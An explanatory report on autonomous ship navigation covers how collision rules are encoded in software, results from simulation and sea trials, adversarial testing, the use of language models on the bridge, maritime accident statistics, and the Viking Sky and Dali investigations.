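In the crossing used earlier to explain situational awareness, own ship is steering north and the other ship is steering west, both at 12 knots. About six minutes later, the other ship is 4 nautical miles away, still on a bearing of 045 degrees, so **r** is (2.83, 2.83) and **v** is still (−12, −12). They will collide in about 14 minutes.

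Under Rule 15, when two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Here, own ship must give way. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard, **v** becomes (−18, −10.4), and it passes astern of the other ship, coming no closer than 1.0 mile. The same two formulas show how much this result depends on when own ship turns and on the other ship.

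| What the ships do | Closest distance | Minutes from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ship alters | 0 | 14 |
| Own ship turns 30° at once | 1.0 mile | 11 |
| Own ship waits until they are 2 miles apart, then turns 30° | 0.5 mile | 13 |
| Own ship waits until they are 2 miles apart, then turns 60° | 1.0 mile | 12 |
| Own ship turns 30° at once, and the other slows to 6 knots | 0.3 mile | 15 |

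These figures treat the ships as points that turn and slow instantly, which makes the late turns look better than they would be.

The formulas don't show whether a mile is enough. That distance may be generous in open water on a clear day, too little in thick fog, and impossible to keep in a busy strait. Researchers often draw a protected zone around the ship, called a ship domain, and treat any intrusion as a risk. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes versions that take the boundary from real traffic data. This captures some of the local custom that officers share, but the distance ships usually keep isn't necessarily the minimum safe distance.

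The last row of the table shows what happens if the other ship slows down to pick up a pilot. An officer who knows there is a pilot station ahead would expect this and leave more room. A programmer could add the pilot station to the chart and program the software to allow for ships slowing there, but somebody has to think of doing this, and then think of every other place that affects how ships move, such as a ferry berth or a fishing ground.

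One also cannot tell from the formulas when the other officer will notice the turn. At night, ships show a green light to starboard and a red one to port. After a 30-degree turn in this example, the other officer would still see own ship's green light for about six minutes, although its white masthead lights would shift. A 50-degree turn would show the red light almost at once, but it would take own ship further off its route than a mile's clearance requires, so a program that minimises the detour would not choose it unless somebody had made visibility to others one of its aims.

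### Which rules come with numbers

The rules that assign roles are mostly geometry. The rules about how to carry out those roles are mostly judgement.

| COLREG | What it settles | What a programmer must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 13, overtaking | A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam | How much room to leave |
| Rule 14, head-on | Both ships turn to starboard | How nearly opposite the courses must be |
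| Rule 15, crossing | The ship with the other to starboard gives way | When circumstances don't allow it to pass astern |
| Rule 8, avoiding action | Act early and make changes large, not a series of small ones | "Ample time", a change others will readily notice, a safe distance |
| Rule 6, safe speed | The factors to consider | The speed |
| Rule 2, responsibility | Following the rules doesn't excuse neglect of ordinary seamanship | What ordinary seamanship requires, and when to depart from the rules |

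Researchers have translated the geometric part into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen before, after or until something else. *Staying on Spec* (2026) builds on these translations so that software can check its own compliance while running. The translations cover the three types of encounter between power-driven ships on the open sea and the two duties, giving way and standing on (holding course and speed).

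In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) had to choose numbers where the rules leave the decision to the officer. Their simulated ships turn about 45 degrees when giving way in a crossing. When overtaking, they aim to stay at least two ship lengths plus two ship widths away, which is about 400 metres for the 175-metre container ship. These choices affect the results. When the researchers allowed 90 seconds for a manoeuvre to remove the risk of collision, a 305-metre tanker complied with all the rules in 83 per cent of encounters. When they allowed 15 seconds more, compliance rose to 92 per cent. The longer limit suits a sluggish ship better, but it is still the researchers' own interpretation of the rules.

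Safe speed is harder to reduce to a setting. Krasowski and colleagues left out Rule 6 because a speed cap would satisfy it trivially. That is reasonable in a simulation of open sea with perfect visibility, but an officer on a real bridge has to weigh the visibility, the traffic, the ship's stopping distance, the depth of water and the shore lights that might hide a small boat's lantern. A program can take all of these as inputs, but the COLREGs don't specify how to combine them, so the programmer either invents a formula or trains a model on speeds that officers have chosen, some of which were too fast.

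Rule 2 holds seafarers responsible for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires, and it allows them to depart from the rules when that is necessary to avoid immediate danger. Software can put avoiding danger ahead of following the other rules. For example, *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) ranks avoiding a collision above keeping to a vessel's assigned role. But nobody has written down a complete list of the special circumstances that Rule 2 covers.

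According to the same work, the COLREGs assign roles to ships in pairs and don't explicitly cover encounters between more than two. A ship may therefore have to hold its course for the vessel on its left while giving way to the one on its right. Officers usually deal with this by acting before either duty becomes pressing, perhaps by slowing down ten minutes earlier. *Posetal Games* offers a systematic way to extend the pairwise rules to any number of ships, though the other ships may resolve the conflict differently.

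### Results in simulation

Simulated tests from 2025 and 2026 range from ships that all follow the rules to ships that are trying to cause a collision.

| Test | Encounters or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, both ships run the software | 2,000 | No collisions |
| Krasowski and colleagues, the other ship never reacts | 2,000 | Collisions in 2.8% (container ship) and 4.1% (tanker) |
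| Krasowski and colleagues, the other ship follows a recorded track | 49 | No collisions |
| A learned navigator on a coastline and in a port | Ten per scenario, apparently for each of three trained copies | Reached the goal safely in 93% and 90% |
| Two ships trained to cause collisions | 100 | Collisions in 68 |

Every collision in Krasowski's tests involved another vessel that failed to do what the rules required. The researchers had left out the duty to make a last-minute manoeuvre, which is unnecessary when every vessel complies, and they recommend adding an emergency mode. A human officer facing a ship that holds its course would start to worry, sound the whistle and eventually turn. The software encoded each vessel's role but not how to respond when another vessel ignored its own, so a better program could presumably avoid many of these collisions.

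*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned navigator, which was trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a network tries actions in a simulator and is rewarded for progress and penalised for collisions. At each step, a safety filter removed any of 18 headings that led to a collision within the next few steps, and the navigator chose from the rest. Each map was 2 kilometres square and held three fixed obstacles and three moving ones. Most of the alternatives reached the goal in 67 to 83 per cent of runs, and one reached it in only 47 per cent of runs in the port.

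One of those alternatives was rewarded for obeying the COLREGs. It succeeded in 83 per cent of runs on the coastline and 77 per cent in the port, worse than the navigator with the filter. But the moving obstacles followed fixed loops and did not react to the ship, so breaking the rules did no harm as long as the ship avoided a collision. Real officers rely on the rules to predict each other's movements, so a ship that avoids obstacles well but unpredictably could still cause trouble in traffic.

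The toughest test is in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), by Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues from two Norwegian research institutions and the classification society DNV. They trained a program to steer two other ships so that the ship under test would collide, rather than choosing the encounters themselves. Each of the two ships could add up to five waypoints, with a limit on how sharply it turned, and the program lost points for abrupt changes. The program caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations against a simple avoidance system that responded by turning to starboard.

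Real ships don't try to hit each other, so the 68 per cent collision rate is not an estimate for real encounters. The test is useful because it finds combinations of moves that make the software fail, and engineers can then decide which of them might happen by accident.

### What happened on real water

Cui and colleagues also put their navigator on a 17-ton uncrewed vessel without further training. The vessel ran at 10 knots, with an operator in the cabin ready to take over, and reached its destinations without a collision. The coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on the chart, but the navigator also had to account for real ships nearby, which it detected through AIS.

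When the researchers trained the network without varying the simulated current, the boat weaved from side to side at sea. When they removed the network's memory of the last few moments, the boat steered erratically and collided with obstacles. A single snapshot of position and speed doesn't show how a hull is responding to current and momentum. The memory gave the software a rough equivalent of part of a ship handler's feel for the vessel, at least on a small, fast boat with jet engines. A loaded bulk carrier responds much more slowly, and its behaviour changes with its cargo.

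Reports of trials on large ships usually give less detail. In August and September 2025, a container ship belonging to the Taiwanese company Evergreen crossed the Pacific from Oakland to Kaohsiung using a system from Samsung Heavy Industries. Smart Maritime Network's *Evergreen completes Pacific crossing with AI autonomous navigation system* (2025) gives totals of 104 guidance operations and 224 automatic control actions without crew intervention. According to Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific*, the system analysed the weather every three hours and saved fuel, and the ship arrived on schedule. These are good results for route and speed control, but neither total is a count of dangerous encounters, which are rare in the middle of the Pacific.

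An earlier Samsung trial, in 2022, is more relevant to collision avoidance. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy, First Success in Autonomous Navigation Collision Avoidance Demonstration* describes a 950-kilometre voyage around South Korea by a university training ship, which avoided other vessels in 29 situations with a risk of collision. The equipment maker ABB tested a tug against several ships on collision courses and against one that behaved erratically. The managing director of the towing company, who was on board, compared the tug's performance to an experienced tug master's. His opinion is useful, but he is a customer, and one person's impression doesn't show how close the tug came to a mistake.

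Japan has gone furthest in making such tests official. Inspectors from its transport ministry check whether an autonomous ship's sensors and route planner work properly, and four ships had passed by March 2026, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). One of them is a ferry that sails among the islands and heavy traffic of the Seto Inland Sea. It passed in two stages, and after the first, people still had to be involved in every task of the navigation system. The foundation's announcement does not include how many encounters the ships faced or how often somebody had to step in.

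### Language models on the bridge

All the systems so far work with positions and speeds. Christensen and colleagues argue that this fails when the right action depends on what something means. A small boat flying a diver's flag may be stationary and easy to avoid, but there are divers under the water around it. A burning vessel needs a much wider berth than its outline alone would require.

The prototype, *Semantic Lookout*, uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and reason about it. A fast monitor first flags anything unusual. Other software draws several short paths over open water on the camera image, and the model picks one or has the ship stay put. The model can't create its own path or change the voyage plan, and a remote operator can override it at any time with a joystick.

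The researchers tried this on 40 harbour scenes and asked people which paths they considered acceptable and which was best. The language model agreed with people more often than simple geometric methods did, and it kept further away from fires. Models that answered within ten seconds understood the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. A ship at 12 knots covers about 60 metres in ten seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a slow harbour craft that has already stopped, but not for a late avoidance turn. In a run on the water, the whole chain worked, from alert to human takeover. With so few scenes, the study supports the idea that such a model can recognise some hazards nobody had programmed, but it can't show how often the model would miss one.

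Other projects use language models to interpret the rules. In *Navigation-GPT* (2025), the model calls separate tools for navigation data, turns the results into text and then produces advice. It also has extra training on examples that follow the COLREGs. Using separate tools is sensible because closest approach can be calculated, so the language model doesn't need to estimate it.

*Llamarine* (2025) presents a language model for the maritime industry. Its developers asked the model what to do about a vessel crossing from the port side, and mentioned that the radar was using speed over ground. The model correctly replied that one's own ship should hold its course and speed, that it may act if the other vessel fails to, and that it should avoid turning to port. This textbook answer would do well in an oral examination, but it depends only on which side the other vessel is on. An experienced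 officer might also ask about the speed setting, because a ship's lights and the rules about aspect depend on the direction in which it is pointing, which can differ from its movement over the ground in a strong current.

Radio talk is harder to encode because two parties have to reach an agreement and keep it. Officers sometimes settle an awkward encounter over VHF, the short-range voice radio on a ship's bridge, for example by asking a ferry to wait while a deep-draught tanker turns. Calls go wrong when someone on the wrong ship answers, or when two officers agree on something unusual and the officer on a third ship doesn't hear about it. Software handling these calls would have to recognise accented speech over noise, work out which ship is calling, check whether the request is safe and then carry out the agreement.

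There is little evidence on how far seamanship can be encoded in navigation software. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator study by Hodne and colleagues, in which people trusted a conversational VHF system less than a human officer. Hodne's team recommended linking the conversation more closely to the navigation software and keeping a remote operations centre in charge. The first recommendation matters for safety as well as trust, because a fluent system that agrees to pass astern while its planner is preparing to cross ahead would be more dangerous than a system that doesn't communicate at all.

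Ships could also exchange their planned routes as data, which Zhang and colleagues recommend standardising. This would remove problems with accents and mistaken identity. It would help least with the vessels that are hardest to predict, such as fishing boats and yachts, until they carried the equipment too.

### What a pass proves

Testing covers only the encounters somebody has chosen, whereas verification, as Sitorus and colleagues define it, proves that a system behaves correctly in every case within stated limits. They consider exhaustive verification impractical for a whole ship because many systems interact and manufacturers often keep their code secret. The alternative is testing, but a test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If n encounters are a random sample of those the ship will meet and none ends in a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that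 the collision rate per encounter is below 3/n.

That limit is about 1 in 670 for 2,000 encounters, and 1 in 16 for the 49 that Krasowski and colleagues took from recorded traffic. Neither set is a random sample, since the researchers picked situations in which the ships' paths crossed, so the true rate in ordinary traffic could be far lower. But with a limit as high as 1 in 16, a few dozen encounters without a collision prove little. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 in this way, testers would need 300,000 encounters without a collision, with the right mix of encounters.

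Recorded traffic can't easily supply enough encounters for these tests. Krasowski's 49 were all that remained after the researchers filtered about 30 gigabytes of position reports from US coastal waters. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (Sun, Zhao and Fu, 2026) addresses the same shortage by training a network on a year of AIS tracks from the Singapore Strait. The network generates new tracks that resemble the real ones, and a second program pairs them and shifts their timing until the ships come dangerously close. This method can produce any number of realistic crossings, but the network generates each track separately, so neither ship responds to the other. It therefore adds variety to the ships' routes but not to how officers react when they become nervous.

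Searching for failures uses computing time better than random sampling does, but the result depends on the search method. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning methods. In one traffic situation, two of them found a way to cause a collision and the third didn't, so an engineer who had used only the third would have recorded a pass. When they changed the system under test to turn to port instead of starboard, collisions fell from 68 in 100 to 19. Collisions rose to 55 after the learning methods had trained against both versions, so most of the initial drop occurred because the methods had not trained against the changed system.

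Seafarers have similar doubts. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) collected complete answers from 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers. Some questioned whether an assistant that can handle isolated encounters could manage a sequence of them, or notice faulty sensors. Tests with two ships and perfect position data don't answer either question.

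Developers reply that the software has to match real watchkeepers, not ideal ones. Satoru Kuwahara, a former seafarer who directs the Japanese project, makes a version of this argument in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), saying that people see poorly at night and that their eyesight and concentration decline with age. This is a fair objection to demands for perfect software, since an officer alone on the bridge at four in the morning may also struggle to apply Rule 2 with subtlety.

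To settle the matter, researchers would have to put officers and software through the same encounters, including those that attackers found, and compare how often each fails. None of the collision tests described here did so. The comparison would also have to allow for shared faults, because an error in a program is present on every ship that runs it, whereas tired officers make different mistakes on different nights. The answer may also vary with the traffic, as Kuwahara's design implies. His system can run an unattended bridge when conditions permit, but allows for people on board to step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable.

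## Accident statistics: how often people cause accidents, and what the figures leave out

People who make arguments like Kuwahara's about tired watchkeepers often say that human error causes about 80 per cent of accidents at sea. Soma, in *New approach to maritime safety needed*, describes this figure as well documented. Accident records don't support the literal reading that a ship with nobody aboard would avoid four accidents out of five, partly because of how investigators count human error and partly because they seldom hear about the accidents that people prevented.

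### Where the 80 per cent comes from

In *Searching for the origins of the myth*, Wróbel (2021) looks for the source of the 80 per cent figure for human error, which he does not treat as established fact. One possible source is a British research board, which in 1976 blamed human error for 80 per cent of accidents. At least one later paper cites the board only through a 1997 article by Goulielmos. Even if the board was right, its figure described ships that had no GPS, AIS or electronic charts.

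It is also unclear what counts as human error. An officer who misreads the radar has made an error, but so has a manager who sends the ship out with too few people, or a shipyard fitter who leaves a valve loose. Soma also argues that leadership or safety culture lay behind several well-known recent accidents. Much of that leadership is ashore and would remain if the crew were removed.

### How European investigators count

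The best recent figures for Europe come from EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), which covers 2015 to 2024. National authorities reported 26,751 events in that decade, 2,659 of them in 2024. Most were marine casualties, which include deaths, serious injuries, collisions, strandings and material damage to a ship. The rest were marine incidents, which endangered the ship or people without causing such harm.

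Investigators examined only 1,123 of these events, about 4 per cent. They investigated 84 per cent of the very serious casualties, which involved a death, the total loss of a ship or severe environmental damage, but less than 1 per cent of the less serious ones. The findings on causes below therefore describe mainly the worst accidents.

An investigator first lists the accident events, which are the things that went wrong leading up to the casualty, and assigns each to a type such as human action or equipment failure. For each event, the investigator then lists contributing factors, the conditions that helped cause it. Suppose an officer turns too late because of tiredness and a badly designed display. The late turn is a human action. Tiredness would presumably go under human behaviour and the display under tools and equipment.

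| What the investigators counted, 2015–2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Accident events that were human actions | 57.7% |
| Contributing factors that lay behind a human action | 64.5% |
| Contributing factors classed as human behaviour | 50.5% |
| Contributing factors in either of these two groups | 78.8% |

The last row is closest to the well-known figure of 80 per cent. EMSA treats all these factors as influenced by the "human element", so in the example both the display and the tiredness count. Excluding factors that count only because they contributed to a human action lowers the share from 78.8 to 50.5 per cent.

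Human behaviour also accounts for 55.7 per cent of the factors behind equipment failures, which adds about 12 percentage points to the total. Some of this is presumably poor maintenance, which removing the crew would not fix.

The overview's summary presents the 78.8 per cent as a share of investigated casualties, but the analysis inside defines it as a share of contributing factors, and one accident can have a dozen of those. The summary also wrongly presents the 64.5 per cent as a share of accident events. The previous edition put that share at 58.4 per cent, according to *EMSA Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2024* from IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors. Anyone comparing the two summaries would think human action had become more common, when the comparable figure had fallen slightly, to 57.7 per cent.

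An article on Encyclopedia.pub widens the count in much the same way. It starts with human action at 67.1 per cent, adds the human factors behind equipment failures and other events, and arrives at more than 81 per cent. The wider count is a legitimate way to see where people are involved in accidents, but it doesn't show how many accidents removing the crew would prevent. Investigators addressed 52 per cent of their recommendations to the ship's owner or company, which suggests that many of the remedies don't depend on the crew.

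### The accidents that didn't happen

Accident records leave out faults that somebody noticed in time. Suppose a fleet's crews cause 20 accidents over some period. In the same period, the ships have 100 dangerous equipment failures, of which the crews catch 95 and the other 5 become accidents. The record will show 25 accidents, 80 per cent of them due to human error, but not the 95 failures that the crews caught.

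If the owner removes the crews, those 20 accidents disappear, but all 100 failures still occur. Automatic systems have to catch more than 75 of them to make the fleet safer. If they catch 60, accidents rise from 25 to 40. These totals leave out any accidents that the software and the shore staff cause. The 80 per cent is the same in every version of the example, so an owner can't use it to work out which one to expect.

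*Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, makes the same objection in general terms. It argues that removing a person from a system also removes some of its error checking. To measure how much is lost, researchers would need a count of the failures that crews caught.

European reporting rules cover some of this, because their definition of a marine incident includes events that would have endangered the ship if nobody had corrected them. EMSA expects incidents to outnumber casualties, yet in 2024 there was only about one reported incident for every four casualties. For Britain, *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*, published by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, gives 596 incidents among 880 reports from merchant ships, or about two for every casualty. British ships are unlikely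 to have eight or nine times as many narrow escapes per accident as other European ships, so most of the gap must come from differences in reporting.

Shore authorities are the main source of the European reports, followed by companies and then ships. The authorities will hear about a ship that drifts into a harbour wall, but not about a pump that an engineer fixed, unless the ship reports it. Company records of near misses, like those Eriksen studied, come closer to covering such repairs, but they too depend on what crews choose to report.

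Insurers' data provide rougher evidence. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) uses worldwide records of ships over 100 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume), a threshold that includes quite small vessels. For each type of incident, dividing total losses by reported incidents shows how often the ship was lost.

| Cause | Incidents, 2016–2025 | Total losses | Share lost |
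|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery damage or failure | 12,991 | 83 | 0.6% |
| Collision between ships | 2,822 | 46 | 1.6% |
| Grounding | 2,512 | 169 | 6.7% |
| Fire or explosion | 1,952 | 180 | 9.2% |

Machinery trouble is by far the most common kind of incident, and more than 99 per cent of cases ended without the loss of the ship. Engineers on board must have repaired some of those ships. Others were towed, or broke down in calm, open water, and would have survived with nobody aboard. The records don't separate these cases. They may also understate the losses caused by machinery trouble, because a ship that sinks after its engine fails in a storm could be recorded as "foundered", the largest category, with 368 losses.

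### One hundred accidents, re-examined without a crew

Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) tried to answer the question more directly in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation safety*. They took reports on 100 past accidents, classified the causes with a scheme for human factors in marine accidents, and imagined each ship as unmanned. They then asked whether each accident would still have happened and, if so, whether its consequences would have been different.

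The researchers expected navigational accidents, such as collisions and groundings, to become less likely without a crew on board. But once an accident had begun, the damage could be much worse, particularly in a fire or a structural failure, because nobody would be there to limit it.

Whether the ship would be safer overall depends on how common each kind of accident is, and the insurer's records allow a rough check. Of the 905 ships lost worldwide between 2016 and 2025, 225 were lost through collision, grounding or contact with a fixed object, and 656 through foundering, fire, machinery failure or hull damage. If crewless ships halved the first group, saving about 112 ships, a 17 per cent increase in the second would cancel the gain. That is a small margin, but many of the ships that foundered would probably have sunk whatever their crews did, so removing crews need not increase their number.

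The study relies on expert judgements about ships nobody had yet built, which is an obvious weakness. A researcher who pictures an unmanned ship with two engines and a system that floods burning compartments with gas will be more hopeful than one who pictures today's ship without its crew. Accident reports may not help much either, since their writers set out to explain what the crew did and had no reason to record what information a machine would have needed.

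The sample also biases the comparison of accident likelihood in favour of unmanned ships. All 100 cases are accidents that crews failed to prevent, so the sample can include accidents that an unmanned ship would have avoided, but not the additional accidents it would have had.

Eriksen's later study is biased in the opposite direction because he started from near misses, most of which the crew had kept from becoming accidents. His results agree with the 2017 study that a ship with no one on board does worse in a fire. They offer little evidence on whether collisions and groundings would become rarer, because most of these happened near port, where he assumed that people would still control the ship. Combining the two samples would still not produce an accident rate, because nobody knows how many near misses there are for each accident.

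### Nobody aboard to be killed

One argument for ships without crews holds despite all these doubts. A crew that stays ashore can't drown in an accident, even if the ship has just as many accidents as before.

EMSA recorded 609 deaths between 2015 and 2024, and 86.5 per cent of the dead were crew. Many died in accidents that affected people rather than the vessel. Of these 352 deaths, 166 followed a slip, stumble or fall, a category that includes going overboard. Better collision avoidance would have saved none of these people, but staying ashore would have kept them away from open hatches and wet ladders, at least while the ship was at sea.

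Fairly few people die on cargo ships in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally* (2026) reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which counts more narrowly. Nineteen of the 22 dead were crew members. Eight people died on cargo ships and another eight on fishing vessels, which are poor candidates for sailing without a crew because they need people to handle the catch. Removing the crew from every cargo ship might therefore have prevented about a third of that year's deaths.

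Moving maintenance ashore would also move some of the danger there, since port workers would climb the same ladders in more of a hurry. MarineLink's *Offshore Safety* (2026) reports seven deaths among employees of offshore marine contractors in 2025, only four of which happened offshore. A fair comparison would count the deaths of everyone who works on the ship, whether at sea or in port.

Crewless ships can still endanger people on other vessels. Collisions account for about a third of the deaths in European accidents to ships, and a container ship with no one aboard can kill everyone on a fishing boat it runs down. The risk to the fishermen depends on how often crewless ships cause accidents, so we need to know that rate even if removing the crew keeps seafarers safe.

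War strengthens the case for crewless ships. By May 2026, attacks on shipping around the Strait of Hormuz had killed at least 11 seafarers. Allianz Commercial puts the number exposed to the conflict at 20,000, some of whom spent months on board under threat of attack. The European casualty figures exclude acts of war and other deliberate harm, so an owner who uses them to estimate how many lives a crewless ship would save will miss the deaths that seafarers can do least to avoid.

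The same conflict also shows the risks a crewless ship would face. Jamming and false satellite signals can disrupt a ship's navigation and AIS, and the insurer mentions GPS interference in its review as a factor in recent collisions and groundings. An officer who distrusts the position on the screen can take a bearing on a lighthouse. A crewless ship would need radar or cameras that could fix its position independently, and its link to shore could be jammed too. Ships trapped in the Gulf missed their scheduled maintenance, which would be a particular problem for a ship designed to have all its maintenance done in port. An owner might accept these risks to the ship to spare the crew, but would still need to find an insurer.

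### How much safe service would be enough

If old accidents can't settle whether crewless ships are as safe as conventional ones, new service eventually could. The amount needed follows from the same reasoning as the limit on collision rates in software tests. If a ship has a small chance r of being lost in any year, the chance of no losses in n ship-years is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95 per cent confidence that the true loss rate is below r, this chance has to be no more than 5 per cent. That happens when rn is about 3, so the crewless fleet needs

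n ≈ 3 / r

ship-years without a loss. One ship-year is one ship in service for a year. With one conventional loss per 4,000 ship-years, a figure that seemed about right until recently, the answer is 12,000.

That figure fits the earlier count of 27 ships lost in 2024, a record low according to IIMS's *Allianz Safety and Shipping Review 2025*. Lloyd's List Intelligence, which supplies the data, has since added sources in other languages, satellite tracking, and more vessels that don't trade internationally. These changes raised the count for 2024 to 79. They also raised the count for 2021 to 91, up from the 54 reported in Allianz's *Shipping losses fall, but Ukraine war, costly issues with large vessels* (2022). The table assumes a world fleet of roughly 110,000 ships over 100 gross tonnage.

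| Conventional losses used | Ships lost per year | Ship-years per loss | Crewless ship-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first count | 27 | 4,100 | 12,200 |
| 2025, as counted in June 2026 | 43 | 2,600 | 7,700 |
| Average for 2021–2025 | 70 | 1,600 | 4,700 |
| 2024, after the recount | 79 | 1,400 | 4,200 |

The five-year average is probably the best guide to the current rate, because some of the losses in 2025 may not be confirmed yet. It gives about 4,700 ship-years. A hundred crewless ships would take 47 years to accumulate that many, and a thousand would take nearly five. Developers would replace the software repeatedly in that time, and after each large change somebody would have to decide whether the earlier years still counted.

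The recount cut the requirement for 2024 by about two-thirds, although ships had not become any safer. It also shows how much the requirement depends on which ships are compared. The world total includes old coasters, tugs and fishing vessels, while a new crewless ship would replace a well-equipped merchant ship that may be much less likely to sink. If that ship's loss rate is half the average, the requirement doubles. The requirement may also rise as crewed ships become safer. *Bulk Carrier Losses Keep Falling, But INTERCARGO Warns New Risks Are Emerging* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the long-term safety record of bulk carriers is still improving.

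The test is also hard to pass. A crewless fleet exactly as safe as the conventional one would lose three ships on average during the trial, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of losing none. That chance would rise to 22 per cent if the crewless fleet had half the conventional loss rate, and to 74 per cent if it had a tenth. The trial could continue after one loss, but the ship-years required would rise from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or roughly 7,500 at the five-year average.

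Counting more frequent events would give an answer sooner. EMSA estimates about 147 reported casualties and incidents a year per thousand cargo ships under European flags. By the same formula, about 20 ship-years without a report would be enough to show a lower rate. Ten ships could complete that in two years.

But minor events are an uncertain guide to disasters. Among the offshore contractors, the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell from 0.30 to 0.27 in 2025, while deaths rose from three to seven. With numbers that small, the rise could be chance, but the falling injury rate did not predict it. Removing the crew also removes a source of reports. The comparison would be fair only if a crewless ship's sensors detected the small fires, leaks and near misses that a crew would have noticed, and its operator reported them.

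## Accident investigations: when people on board saved the ship and when they failed it

Official investigators can often reconstruct what an engineer or officer did in the critical minutes of an accident, which accident totals cannot show. They use interviews, alarm logs and the voyage data recorder, which stores the ship's movements and the sound on the bridge. They investigate to prevent further accidents and leave questions of guilt to the courts.

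When the cruise ship *Viking Sky* and the container ship *Dali* lost power, people on board had to respond. The container ship *NCL Salten* ran straight into the shore, and the container ship *Solong* ran straight into another vessel, each with an officer on watch. In each of the four cases, could a remote operator with cameras and controls have done at least as well as the people on board, and would software have prevented the trouble from starting?

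### *Viking Sky*: a blackout close to the rocks

On 23 March 2019, *Viking Sky* was carrying 1,374 people through a forecast storm across Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast with many shallows. One of the four diesel generators that powered its propellers was out of action, waiting for parts. The timeline comes from *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the official report by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA).

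| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:02–09:04 | Four alarms indicate low lubricating oil in generator 4's tank; the engineers on watch acknowledge them and add no oil |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down because of low oil pressure |
| 13:56 | Engineers restart generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship loses propulsion and steering |
| 14:00 | The captain sends a Mayday and orders both anchors down, but they drag |
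| 14:12 | Engineers start pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | Generator 2 runs again under manual control |
| 14:27 | The ship drifts over a rock 10 metres below the surface |
| 14:31 | Engineers connect the port propulsion motor |
| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors work, and the ship can move slowly ahead |
| 15:03 | The first helicopter is in position |
| 17:05 | The first tug arrives |

The oil tanks were too empty for such rough weather. As the ship rolled and pitched, the suction pipes drew in air, the oil pressure fell and the engines shut down automatically to prevent damage. To restart one, the engineers first had to pump in more oil. They then had to clear the shutdown alarm at the engine, start the engine there and do another reset in the control room. A few attempts failed because they took these steps in the wrong order.

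Once the propulsion motors were running, the chief engineer controlled them by hand. The propellers kept coming out of the water, which made the motors race and cut out, so an electrician stood by to reset them. By then the ship was about one ship's length from running aground, less than two minutes away at its average drift of 4 knots. NSIA concludes that the ship would have grounded before any helicopter or tug arrived if the engineers had not restored propulsion.

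The crew had also helped to cause the emergency. They had gradually stopped trusting the unreliable sensors in the oil tanks and had lowered the levels at which the alarms sounded. That morning an engineer measured the tanks by hand and considered the levels normal. Generator 2's tank held 3.0 cubic metres, compared with 6.8 when the ship was new, although some of the difference was oil circulating in the running engine. After the blackout, the engineers took 14 minutes to start adding oil, even though their screens had shown low oil pressure since the first shutdowns. They faced about 1,000 alarms in ten seconds and had never practised recovering from a full blackout without a standby generator.

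People ashore made mistakes too. The shipyard designed oil tanks that did not meet international rules, and the classification society approved them. The management company never told its crews how full to keep the tanks, although engineers on a sister ship had asked the engine manufacturer in 2016. The company also let the ship sail with three generators, which left it without the backup that the rules for passenger ships require. In the *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the director general of the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the government's shipping regulator, says it does not endorse some of the report's conclusions and recommendations.

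A remote operator could not have restarted this ship, because somebody had to stand next to the engine. Designers could move the resets, valves and starting controls to a screen ashore, and the operator could then follow the same steps as the crew, perhaps with a specialist on the telephone. But the operator would have depended on the oil sensors that the crew had learned to ignore, and could not have checked them by hand. Cameras would not have helped much with the passengers. Shortly after the ship regained power, a wave broke down a door and flooded one of the rooms where passengers had gathered, and everyone there had to move. Crew members also had to be on deck to take the guide line from the helicopter.

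Software that topped up the oil at every alarm might well have prevented the blackout. NSIA's simulations suggest that the engines would have kept running if the tanks had been at the highest level the manufacturer recommended. But a programmer would have needed to know the right level for these tanks, which nobody had worked out. When the sister ship's engineers asked, the manufacturer could not give a clear answer because the shipyard had designed the tanks.

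### *Dali*: four minutes from a bridge

The 300-metre container ship *Dali* left Baltimore in the early hours of 26 March 2024 with 21 crew and two pilots on board. Its tugs had left it, as was normal there, 17 minutes before the first blackout. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, in 2025.

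The trouble began when a loose wire lost contact. Somebody had fitted a label band too close to its end, so the wire did not go fully into its connector. A circuit breaker then opened and cut the low-voltage supply to the lights, steering pumps and cooling pumps. The main engine shut down automatically because its cooling water had lost pressure.

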